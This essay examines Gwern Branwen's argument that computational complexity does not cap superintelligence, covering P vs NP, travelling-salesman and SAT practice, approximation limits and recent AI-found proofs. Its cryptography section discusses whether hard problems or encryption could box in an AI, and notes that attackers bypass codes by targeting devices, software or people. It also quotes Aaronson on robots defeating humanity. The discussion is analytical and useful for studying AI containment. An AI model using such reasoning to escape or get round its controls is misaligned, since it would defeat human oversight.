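# Gwern's "Complexity no Bar to AI": do computational limits rule out superintelligence?

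## The claim that complexity limits AI, and the essay's target

*Complexity no Bar to AI* is an essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who covers statistics, psychology and artificial intelligence at Gwern.net. It responds to an argument based on computational complexity theory. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) describes this field as the study of the resources, such as time, space and randomness, needed to solve computational problems. For many important problems, nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Some critics of the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, infer that AI will face the same limits as people, and so can't get far ahead of them or improve itself quickly. Branwen thinks this inference fails at nearly every step.

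Branwen began the essay in 2014 and has kept revising it on the same page. In the site's *Changelog*, Branwen warns that this way of working is "often so incremental" that readers have trouble following it. The two blog posts that the essay mainly answers date from early 2014, and the writer William Hertling had replied to both by February. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, linked to the essay in its August newsletter (MIRI 2016). The present text also mentions AlphaGo (the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016), the strongest chess engine "as of 2016", the state of Go "as of 2018", the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, and a 2021 paper on the mistakes of professional Go players. Much of the best evidence for the argument arrived after Branwen first made it, which is to the argument's credit, but the essay is not a 2014 forecast of those results.

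### What complexity theorists measure

Complexity theorists describe an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, by how its running time grows with n, the size of its input. A program that looks for duplicates in a list of n names by comparing every name with every other makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten names, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. As n grows, the n² term dominates, so theorists write O(n²), "big-O of n squared", and ignore the rest. Ten times as many names takes roughly a hundred times as much work. Merge sort, Branwen's example of an efficient algorithm, sorts a list in O(n log n) time, or about 10,000 comparisons for a thousand names and 20 million for a million.

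Big-O leaves out the constant factor, a multiplier that depends on the hardware and how carefully the code is written. A program that takes 2n² steps to process a list of n items and one that takes 200n² are both O(n²), but the first is a hundred times faster and can process a list ten times as long in the same time.

Theorists also tend to quote the worst case, the running time on the hardest input of a given size. Quicksort, another sorting method, picks one item, puts the smaller items on one side and the larger on the other, and repeats this on each side. A simple version that always picks the first item needs about 11,000 comparisons to sort a thousand items in random order, but 499,500 if the items are already in order.

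P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Checking whether a list contains a duplicate is one such problem. NP is the class of problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that anyone can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether the letters in a logical formula made of three-part clauses can each be set to true or false so that every clause is true. For the formula (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D), setting A and C to true works, and this is quick to check. Trying every setting soon becomes impractical, because n letters allow 2ⁿ of them, which is 16 for four letters and about a thousand trillion for fifty. Much better methods exist, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every formula.

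Every problem in P is also in NP, and the open P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and twenty allow about 60,000 trillion.

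All these labels describe families of problems whose size can grow without limit, not single tasks. Branwen is loose about this, writing that problems like the travelling salesman "become NP-hard" as the data increases, when the problem is NP-hard throughout and only the running time grows. Go is a clearer example. Theorists rate Go on boards of arbitrary size as at least as hard as anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and Branwen uses that label for the game AlphaGo plays. In the Hacker News thread that tmfi opened under the title *Complexity No Bar to AI*, a commenter objected that people and programs play on a board of fixed size. A fixed board has finitely many positions, so a table could in principle list the right move for each, which makes the running time formally constant, O(1), even though the table would be too big to fit in the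 universe. The complexity class therefore does not show whether the real 19-by-19 game is hard or easy.

### Naam, Myhrvold and Walsh

The novelist Ramez Naam wrote the two 2014 posts as a guest on the blog of another novelist, Charlie Stross, and later put an updated version of one on his own site. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which AI advances very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. This would supposedly happen through an intelligence explosion, with AI systems designing better AI systems at an increasing pace. Naam thought this almost certainly wrong because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly".

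Naam's example was computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet the work is still hard. Modeling atoms and molecules exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Chemists therefore approximate, but even their fastest and least accurate methods scale as N². Naam argued that if designing intelligence were like that, each AI would improve on its predecessor by less than the one before, and the process would level off.

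In the follow-up, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, which Branwen quotes at length, Naam applied this to minds. He argued that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1. The difficulty might rise with the square or cube of the target intelligence, or exponentially, as he said it does for exact solutions to the travelling salesman problem, for quantum simulation and for some cases of protein folding. In a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart, almost any difficulty that rose faster than linearly prevented a runaway.

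Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, used complexity to argue that people will still have work. In the passage Branwen quotes, he notes that theorists have proved some mathematical problems to be permanently challenging or impossible for computers, and concludes that people who work at that boundary need not fear for their jobs. He describes intelligence as a huge collection of tasks of widely differing complexity, and says that machines will take over more of them but an expanding universe of work will stay with humans. His argument depends on an assumption he does not defend, that people are exempt from these limits. A problem that is NP-hard for a computer is also NP-hard for a mathematician. Branwen points out that chess and Go, which Myhrvold cites as machine successes, are also hard in the relevant sense. The everyday skills Myhrvold thought safest, running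 over rough terrain and interpreting body language, were difficult for the machines of the time, but no complexity theorem explains why.

The most careful version of this claim comes from the AI researcher Walsh (2016), whose *The Singularity May Never Be Near* gives six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. The last is that even exponential improvement cannot overcome computational complexity. In 3-SAT, for example, a computer that tries every combination can handle only one more variable each time its speed doubles, so exponential growth in speed produces only linear growth in the size of problem it can solve. The gain is smaller for algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially, and there is none for undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Walsh acknowledged that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, and that much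 of AI consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that solve in practice problems that are intractable in the worst case. He still made the weaker claim that heuristics have limits too, and that some classes of problem will defeat even a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers.

### The argument, step by step

Branwen fills in the gaps between such remarks and arrives at an argument of eight steps, here in paraphrase:

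1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces, whether the agent is a human or a machine, belong to hard complexity classes.
2. An agent can solve problems from those classes only when they are small.
3. Where only small problems are solvable, the best agent solves problems only slightly larger than its rivals can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
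6. So an AI that became the best agent would make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AIs will make little difference in the long run.

Steps 1 to 5 are premises, step 7 extends the result from one AI to all AIs, and steps 6 and 8 are conclusions. Branwen accepts that the conclusions follow but denies the premises.

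None of the three critics asserted step 8. Naam called the arrival of human-level digital minds "a pretty tremendous thing" and denied only that they would instantly bootstrap themselves to godlike powers. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and a large effect on work and war. Myhrvold expected machines to take over a growing share of jobs. Branwen combines their arguments into a bolder claim than any of them made. Naam's real claim was about speed, so refuting the composite weakens his position less than the essay's tone suggests.

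Branwen's parable of the worms also challenges the composite argument. Two roundworms with 302 neurons each debate whether a far brainier "transworm" could exist. The sceptical worm reasons that optimal maze navigation is exponentially difficult, so extra neurons would bring ever smaller gains, and a transworm would need tremendous resources to solve worm problems only slightly better. A week later, a property developer flattens their compost heap. The sceptic's reasoning is recognisably the composite argument, and it leads to a false conclusion about humans, so some step in it must be wrong, at least for worms. The parable does not show whether the same step is wrong when the argument is applied to humans and AI.

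Branwen replies to five of the numbered steps under separate headings. The reply to premise 1 lists ways around hard problems, including approximation, randomness and changing the problem. Branwen argues that premise 3 leaves out constant factors and the option of using more computers, premise 4 leaves out contests in which a small advantage wins the prize, and premise 5 leaves out compounding. The reply to step 7 is that software is easy to copy. Hertling had made much the same point to Naam in 2014, noting that there are perhaps hundreds or low thousands of very strong human chess players, while millions of computers can run the best chess program.

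Premise 2 has no heading, which is odd, because the replies under premise 1 are mostly replies to premise 2. A delivery firm that settles for a route slightly longer than the best one shows that one can get useful answers to a hard problem at large sizes, which contradicts premise 2, but it doesn't change the complexity class of the travelling salesman problem. Branwen could answer that the firm's real task was never the exact problem, in which case premise 1 is the false one. Either way, the complexity argument has a problem, because it depends on "task" meaning the exact, general problem in premise 1 and what people want done by premise 4.

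Branwen writes that "any of these independent objections being true destroys the argument". He is right about the argument, because a chain of reasoning with a false premise proves nothing. But the conclusion could still be true for some unrelated reason, for instance if advanced AI stayed too expensive to run. A commenter in the tmfi thread, evidently Branwen, makes the good general point that even a formally valid impossibility proof often shows only that one of its premises is wrong.

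The objections are also less independent than Branwen suggests. People can use approximate methods too, so the success of approximation does not by itself give AI an advantage over them. Branwen needs the reply to premise 3 to establish that advantage.

Complexity classes are still useful as evidence of how hard a problem is. A LessWrong contributor who recommended the essay, in a post also called *Complexity no Bar to AI*, at first wrote that a problem's class is approximately no evidence of anything. A commenter objected that sorting's O(n log n) complexity is a good sign that sorting is easy, and that the complexity class of quantum simulation is a good sign that it is hard. The contributor rightly withdrew the strong claim.

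### Intelligence has no agreed size

One Hacker News reader accepted Branwen's broad conclusion, but for a different reason. The reader argued that complexity theory needs a mathematically defined problem with a size n, and that nobody has anything close to a mathematical definition of intelligence. The reader doubted that it was even meaningful to ask how the difficulty of a conversation grows with its length.

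This problem affects the original claim at least as much as the reply. In Naam's chemistry, N measures the size of the system under study. In "designing intelligence is an N² problem", N is instead the level of intelligence one hopes to reach, which has no unit. Branwen also objects that it is unclear which inputs and outputs Naam's equation relates. Without a unit, the exponent means very little. Suppose three minds score 1, 2 and 3 on a test and cost 1, 4 and 9 to build. The difficulty is then quadratic in the score. If the test is regraded so that they score 1, 4 and 9, the difficulty becomes linear, even though the minds and their costs are unchanged. Walsh concedes a version of this point when he notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, but he then simply assumes that some appropriate scale exists.

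Baumbart's spreadsheet uses a better definition of intelligence, the ability to do AI research and development, which people could at least try to measure. But then how steeply the difficulty rises has to be found by studying research, and can't be determined from theorems about 3-SAT or the travelling salesman problem.

Branwen also takes a scale of intelligence for granted when comparing how animals rank in neuron count and cleverness, or when calling the range of human intelligence "very small". This weakness matters less for Branwen's argument, though, because a critic who says that complexity caps intelligence needs a scale to state where the cap is, while Branwen needs only to show that nobody has derived such a cap.

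## Worst cases, average cases and approximate answers

A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns methods that handle every possible input, always return the exact best answer, and stay fast even on the worst input. Someone who gives up one of these demands may get a useful answer quickly. Branwen lists seven ways round a hardness result, in roughly increasing order of practical importance:

1. Discover that the problem is easier than people thought, because a proof was wrong, did not cover quantum computers, or depended on a conjecture that later failed, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October 2026.
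2. Use a randomised method that is sometimes wrong, and repeat it until an error is less likely than a hardware fault.
3. Settle for speed on typical inputs.
4. Specialise. The O(n log n) limit on sorting applies only to methods that compare items, so a program can sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100 faster by counting how often each mark occurs.
5. Accept an approximation.
6. Change the problem, or the surroundings, into something a machine finds easier.
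7. Work on problems that people can't or won't attempt, such as working out from a photograph's pixels where in the world someone took it.

Randomness deserves its low rank because it probably doesn't make hard problems easy. Most theorists believe that any problem a randomised algorithm solves in polynomial time also has a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm, though randomness can still make programs simpler and faster. Branwen's case depends mostly on typical inputs, approximation and changing the problem.

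### The travelling salesman in practice

The best algorithms with a guaranteed running time for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026). For 85,900 cities, that number has 25,859 digits. Yet in 2005 and 2006, a team used a program called Concorde to find the exact shortest tour through 85,900 points. Branwen cites this example, and the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* traces the problem to a chip-design task at Bell Laboratories.

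A program called LKH finds very short tours, and another, Concorde, calculates a lower bound on the length of any tour. To do this, Concorde lets the salesman be split between roads, half on one and half on another. It requires only that the fractions arriving at each city add up to one, and that the fractions leaving it do too. Linear programming, a fast technique for minimising a total under such conditions, finds the shortest arrangement. Every real tour meets the same conditions, so no real tour can be shorter. Concorde then raises the bound by adding further conditions that all real tours meet. If the bound reaches the length of LKH's best tour, that tour must be the shortest.

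In March 2025 the team found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, the largest problem on a road map that anyone had solved exactly. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The team's largest exact solution of any kind is a tour of 119,614 stars, although the University of Waterloo's *hyg119614* notes that this splits into two problems, with 109,399 stars in an inner core and 10,215 on an outer sphere.

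Lower bounds also show how good an approximate tour is when nobody knows the best one. Branwen cites a tour through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of optimal, but dates it slightly too early, to 2007. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* dates the lower bound to June 2007, when the best known tour was about 0.067% above it. The 0.0474% figure fits a tour that Keld Helsgaun found in October 2011. Yuichi Nagata set the current record in October 2025 with a tour at most 0.0471% above the optimum. The true gap may be smaller, since nobody has improved the lower bound since 2007. The fourteen years of work between these two records shortened a tour of 7.5 million kilometres by about 22 kilometres, which supports Branwen's remark that the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computation. For 1.33 billion stars, the University of Waterloo's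 *3D Star TSPs* lists a tour within 0.38% of optimal.

The number of cities is a poor guide to how much computation an exact tour takes. A tour of 49,687 British pubs took 250 years of processor time, spread over many machines, while one of 57,912 Dutch monuments took 97 years, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The tour of the 109,399 core stars took only 128 days, according to the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*. It had more than twice as many points as the pub tour but took about one seven-hundredth of the computing. Better software may explain part of the difference, but much clearly depends on how the points are arranged, which a formula in n leaves out.

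AI systems can now exploit this sort of structure too. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, proved that the best known solutions to three open problems in MIPLIB, a standard library of optimisation problems, could not be improved. Each proof took 11 to 34 minutes, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026).

### Typical inputs need a distribution

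3-SAT and its relatives have a similar record. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one letter, works out what this forces, and continues until it finishes or hits a contradiction. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not B or not C or D) and (not C or not D). If the solver has set B and C to true, the first clause forces D to be true and the second forces it to be false. The solver traces the contradiction to B and C and adds a new clause, (not B or not C), so it never tries that pair of values again. This clause rules out a quarter of all settings, however many other letters the formula has.

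Branwen quotes a result by the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen, whose program translated a satellite-scheduling problem into a formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. Not counting the translation, the program found a solution in 14.5 seconds, and it never had to undo a guess. Engineers produce such formulas from circuits, programs and timetables, where a few choices usually settle many others and most parts interact only with their neighbours. A solver can exploit this structure, though theorists still can't fully explain why CDCL works so well. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will ever beat CDCL in practice.

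Random formulas, whose clauses a program picks at random, lack this structure. Their difficulty depends largely on the ratio of clauses to variables. Almost every formula with few clauses has a solution that is easy to find, and in formulas with very many clauses, contradictions turn up early. The hardest formulas lie near a threshold of about 4.27 clauses per variable, where a solver that handles industrial formulas with millions of variables can fail on formulas with a few hundred.

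Calling 3-SAT easy or hard "on average" is meaningless without specifying which formulas are included in the average. For lists of a thousand items in random order, the simple version of quicksort averages about 11,000 comparisons, but the average rises to about 255,000 if half the lists are already sorted. Branwen's point about average cases is therefore an empirical claim that the problems people care about tend to come from favourable distributions. The evidence for this is good for delivery routes and circuit checking, but no theorem extends it to every task an AI might face.

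Critics of AI can make the opposite mistake and treat a result about arbitrary inputs as a result about the inputs that matter. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many clean examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviours. She may use any learning method, present or future, to find a program of length at most K that picks an appropriate behaviour more often than chance. Her probability of finding such a program and the program's margin over chance need only be at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the length of the description of a situation.

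The proof links this task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random strings, each labelled yes or no, and guarantees that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. In 2022 the theorist Shuichi Hirahara showed that telling these two situations apart is intractable. But if Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could tell them apart by running it on the labelled strings, repeatedly if necessary, and checking whether any resulting program beat chance on fresh ones. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no fast learning method exists, and that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately.

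Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. They therefore showed that no method learns quickly from every such distribution, which theorists had known in outline since the 1980s. Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics would be the same if human behaviour were replaced with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because SAT in general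 is hard, when a computer can solve the formula quickly if each clause has only two letters.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that their generous assumptions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Clean data makes the engineer's job easier, but having to cope with any distribution makes it harder, so the result isn't necessarily a lower bound. A defender might reply that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts, because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including encryption. Guerzhoy accepts that no learner could predict messages encrypted with a secret key it never sees, but finds this uninteresting unless someone shows that the unlearnable parts matter. He claims to have shown only that the question is open, not that human-level AI is learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses the dispute as an example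 of how stating a sceptical argument formally can expose its flaws.

Even if the proof were sound, it would matter less to Branwen's argument than it seems to, because Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people rather than outperform them. A superhuman chess program, for example, would predict human moves badly because its own moves are better.

### Go, protein folding and changing the problem

A program can succeed at a task without solving the formal problem behind it, as AlphaGo did in Go. In an online discussion of Branwen's essay, a reader who studies complexity theory considered the problem of working out who wins, and by how much, from a random Go position. The reader thought that a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy might not solve this before the heat death of the universe. To beat human players, who could not compute perfect play either, AlphaGo only needed to choose better moves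 than they did in positions that come up in real games. Learned estimates and a limited search were enough for this.

Protein folding, which Naam cited as exponentially difficult in some cases, is a similar example. Theorists had proved that finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard in simplified models. Yet AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, and DeepMind has since released predictions for about 200 million proteins. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness results, because AlphaFold works on proteins that evolution has selected, most of which fold reliably within seconds or less. It also learned from a large database of known structures and from the sequences of related proteins, and it predicts the finished shape without simulating how the chain gets there.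 So it relies on typical inputs, approximation and a changed problem. It does less well on proteins with few known relatives and on those with no fixed shape, as one would expect of a method fitted to a particular distribution.

People can also change the world to suit the machine. Branwen mentions warehouse owners who put barcodes on the floor so that robots can always locate themselves, and self-driving cars with laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Branwen also cites John von Neumann's idea, as the physicist Freeman Dyson paraphrased it, that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. The complexity theorist objected that hard problems come up naturally and that people can't always avoid them. Evaluating a Go position, for instance, is hard but involves nothing unstable to control. Branwen replied that weather, unlike Go boards, occurs in nature,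 and that people now forecast it far better than in von Neumann's day.

Neither example shows how often hard problems can be avoided. Barcodes on the floor would not help anyone predict how the world will respond to a political manoeuvre, which the theorist suspected might be fundamentally impossible.

### Some problems resist approximation too

Theorists can state some limits of approximation exactly. MAX-3SAT asks for a setting that satisfies as many clauses of a formula as possible. If every clause has three different letters, only one of the eight ways to set them makes the clause false. Tossing a coin for each letter therefore satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses (87.5%) on average. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction, not even 88%, unless P equals NP. This holds even when some setting satisfies every clause.

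The unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns another kind of puzzle. Each point in a network takes one of k values, and each link has a rule by which the value at one end fixes the value at the other. If all the rules can hold together, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each value at one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that it becomes very hard once a few rules must fail, so that for large enough k it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks where 99% of the rules can hold from those where at most 1% can. Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, with a computer-checked version, in October 2026.

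The proof settles limits that theorists had derived from the conjecture. One concerns dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Theorists already knew that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm could guarantee more than about 94.1%, and the proof lowers that limit to 87.8%. Similar results cover a wide family of problems where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Håstad's result for MAX-3SAT never depended on the conjecture.

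These theorems support Walsh's weaker claim, that approximation has limits even for a superhuman intelligence. But they too limit only what an algorithm can guarantee on the worst inputs, so a solver that satisfies every clause of a formula from a chip manufacturer does not contradict Håstad's theorem.

A small change in a problem can also greatly affect how well it can be approximated. If the distances between cities can be any numbers, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour at most a thousand times as long as the shortest, unless P equals NP. The proof starts with a map of n cities and gives every existing road a length of 1 and every missing road a length of 1,000n. A tour that uses only existing roads has length n, and any other is more than a thousand times as long. An algorithm with that guarantee would therefore reveal whether a tour on existing roads exists, which is itself an NP-hard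 question. This proof doesn't work if the cities are points on a flat map with straight-line distances, because a direct trip is then never longer than a detour. In the late 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found polynomial-time methods for this version that get within any chosen percentage of the optimum. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard in both versions, so a delivery firm that knew only that its problem was NP-hard could not tell whether a fast algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal route.

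### Cryptography and barriers for AI

Cryptography is a harder case for Branwen's argument, because cryptographers try to remove every shortcut. A code that failed for half of all keys would be useless, so they need problems that are hard on typical inputs, which NP-hardness does not guarantee. They choose both the problem and the distribution of keys, and discard schemes found to have exploitable structure.

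The complexity theorist used this to argue that a superintelligence would beat humans even at hard tasks but would not be omnipotent. People who knew the stakes could use simple devices that run only a text editor and an encryption program, and the AI could not read their messages without breaking the code or getting physical access to the devices. Branwen replied that real attackers seldom need to break the code, because they can target the devices, the software or the people at either end. The essay makes the same point using Edward Snowden's leaked documents about the US National Security Agency, and concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring large numbers is often among the least important parts of a system's security.

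The theorist answered that if an AI needs physical access, it has a limit and people know what to defend. Branwen compared this to knowing that one should buy low and sell high. Both have a point, and they disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Branwen's conclusion already grants that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. But a limit on one way of attacking a system offers little protection if the others are easier.

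Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, draws a much more optimistic conclusion. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that fears of superintelligence depend on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, while complexity theory has settled theorems about what any computer can do. He suggests that people who want barriers around AI should build them from hard problems, as cryptographers do. Even if nobody does, he expects hard problems to be common enough in nature to contain AI.

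Adams is right that an AI without the key can't read properly encrypted data, however intelligent it is, and engineers can use this to protect particular files or commands. His claim about natural barriers is much weaker. His three examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Computers routinely solve large instances of the first two, and fast algorithms get within any chosen percentage of the best packing. A box made of such problems would hold an AI only if escaping required exact answers to the worst cases. Adams also can't infer much about the limits of intelligence while insisting that "intelligence" has no technical meaning.

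### How much a complexity class reveals

The commenter who made the LessWrong contributor retreat from "no evidence" called complexity "a decent heuristic", especially if one looks up the average-case complexity of an approximation rather than the worst-case complexity of an exact answer. This is good advice but hard to follow, because theorists have far fewer such results and most people quote only the label "NP-hard". Another commenter found complexity classes most useful as a warning that a particular method will never scale. For example, exact reasoning in large networks of probabilities won't produce general intelligence however much computing power one adds, so a researcher should look for a different method.

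By November 2026 Fortnow thought people were running out of real-world problems for which they still needed P = NP. He asked what, apart from breaking codes, it would let people do that they can't already do by other means. In 2022 he had predicted a world with most of the benefits of P = NP and with cryptography still intact, but he had not imagined that AI would be finding proofs for him within five years.

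His question also has its clearest answer in mathematics. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were fast in practice, a computer could find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. Fortnow noted that the system behind OpenAI's October release solved under 10% of the problems it received.

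## Constant factors and the value of a small advantage

Branwen argues that AI could get ahead of people who use the same shortcuts. This challenges premise 3, the claim that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Two agents can face the same asymptotic scaling and still differ enormously in their constant factors. Branwen notes that careful code and specialised chips can make a program run orders of magnitude faster. A powerful agent can also buy more computers. Naam's argument assumes a fixed amount of computing, but Branwen thinks this assumption would suit only an AI confined to a single machine.

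The value of extra speed depends on how running time grows with problem size. This table shows how much larger a problem a faster agent can solve in the same time.

| Running time | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
| N² | about 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| N³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
| 2ᴺ | about 10 more units | about 20 more units |

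Naam's chemistry example falls in the second row, where a millionfold advantage in speed lets a chemist model systems a thousand times larger. That is much more than "slightly". Premise 3 is about right for the last row. Going from 50 units to 100 takes a speed-up of about a thousand trillion, and a million computers that are each a million times faster add only 40 units. Branwen writes that increases of thousands or millions of times can overcome asymptotic scaling. That is true when the scaling is polynomial, but an AI facing exponential scaling would have to rely on typical inputs being easier than the worst case, or accept approximate answers, as people do.

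Extra machines also help only if the work can be divided among them. If a twentieth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of computers can make it more than 20 times faster. People can rent the same computers as an AI and run the same solvers, so a lasting advantage has to come partly from better methods.

In a passage that Branwen quotes, Scott Aaronson argues that if P does not equal NP, brains are probably limited in the same way as computers, so the result wouldn't favour either. He says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that were better than the imperfect heuristics people got from evolution, not a way to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

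In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson gives a similar answer to a reader who asked how people can do mathematics at all if it is so hard. He calls mathematics a hit-or-miss business that depends on evolved heuristics and a few thousand years of accumulated ideas. But he warns that people who ask for an optimal solution often end up with the hard cases. His remark in Branwen's essay removes one reason for thinking that AI can't get far ahead of humans. How much heuristics can improve on ours is a separate question that has to be answered task by task.

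### Better scaling with worse constants

Constant factors can also make a theoretically superior method useless. Branwen quotes a quip attributed to the computer scientist Alan Perlis, that for every polynomial-time algorithm there is an exponential one he would rather run. Suppose a polynomial algorithm takes n¹⁰ steps and an exponential one takes 1.1ⁿ. For an input of size 100, the polynomial algorithm needs 10²⁰ steps and the exponential one about 14,000. The exponential algorithm remains faster until n reaches about 685.

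The computer scientist Richard Lipton uses the term "galactic algorithms" for algorithms that scale very well but have constant factors too large for practical use. Branwen's example is the Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for an n-by-n table. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and programmers use his method. Coppersmith–Winograd has an even lower exponent, but it is faster only on matrices too large for any modern computer.

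Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2. An engineer choosing a program to multiply matrices in practice still has to know the constant factors.

OpenAI's October release also included a faster method for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. For a billion data points, the improvement in scaling saves less than one part in a billion, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, did not expect anyone to deploy the method soon, but thought mathematicians who understood the ideas in the release would find practical uses for some of them.

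To illustrate constant factors, Branwen suggests that chemistry might be intractable on ordinary hardware but feasible on a quantum computer with a few hundred qubits. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that researchers expect quantum computers to scale better at such simulations, although each operation takes far more resources. The example therefore involves better scaling with worse constant factors, so it doesn't support the reply to premise 3.

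### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that an algorithm from 1985 solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 1.618ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is over a billion times fewer steps than trying every setting. Later researchers lowered the base. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that it can't be lowered past some number greater than 1. Formally, their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that for some c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on its worst inputs. A stronger version, SETH, held that the lowest possible base approaches 2 as the clauses get longer. Theorists used the two conjectures to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard.

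On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted both. For clauses of any fixed length, its algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of C × n × (log log n / √log n) steps, where C is a constant that OpenAI did not state. The fraction in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every c, but the fraction shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million letters and still 0.38 for 10⁸⁰ letters, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

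Anthropic also had a refutation. Its *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies checked a version of their result in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. OpenAI also asked the MIT theorist Ryan Williams to lead an outside review, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the conjecture. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before the release. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) notes that they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore ideas for it.

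*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper using the formula (A or B) and (B or C), which is small enough to check by hand. Five of the eight possible settings of A, B and C satisfy it. The clauses share B, so one can't count the solutions to each separately and multiply.

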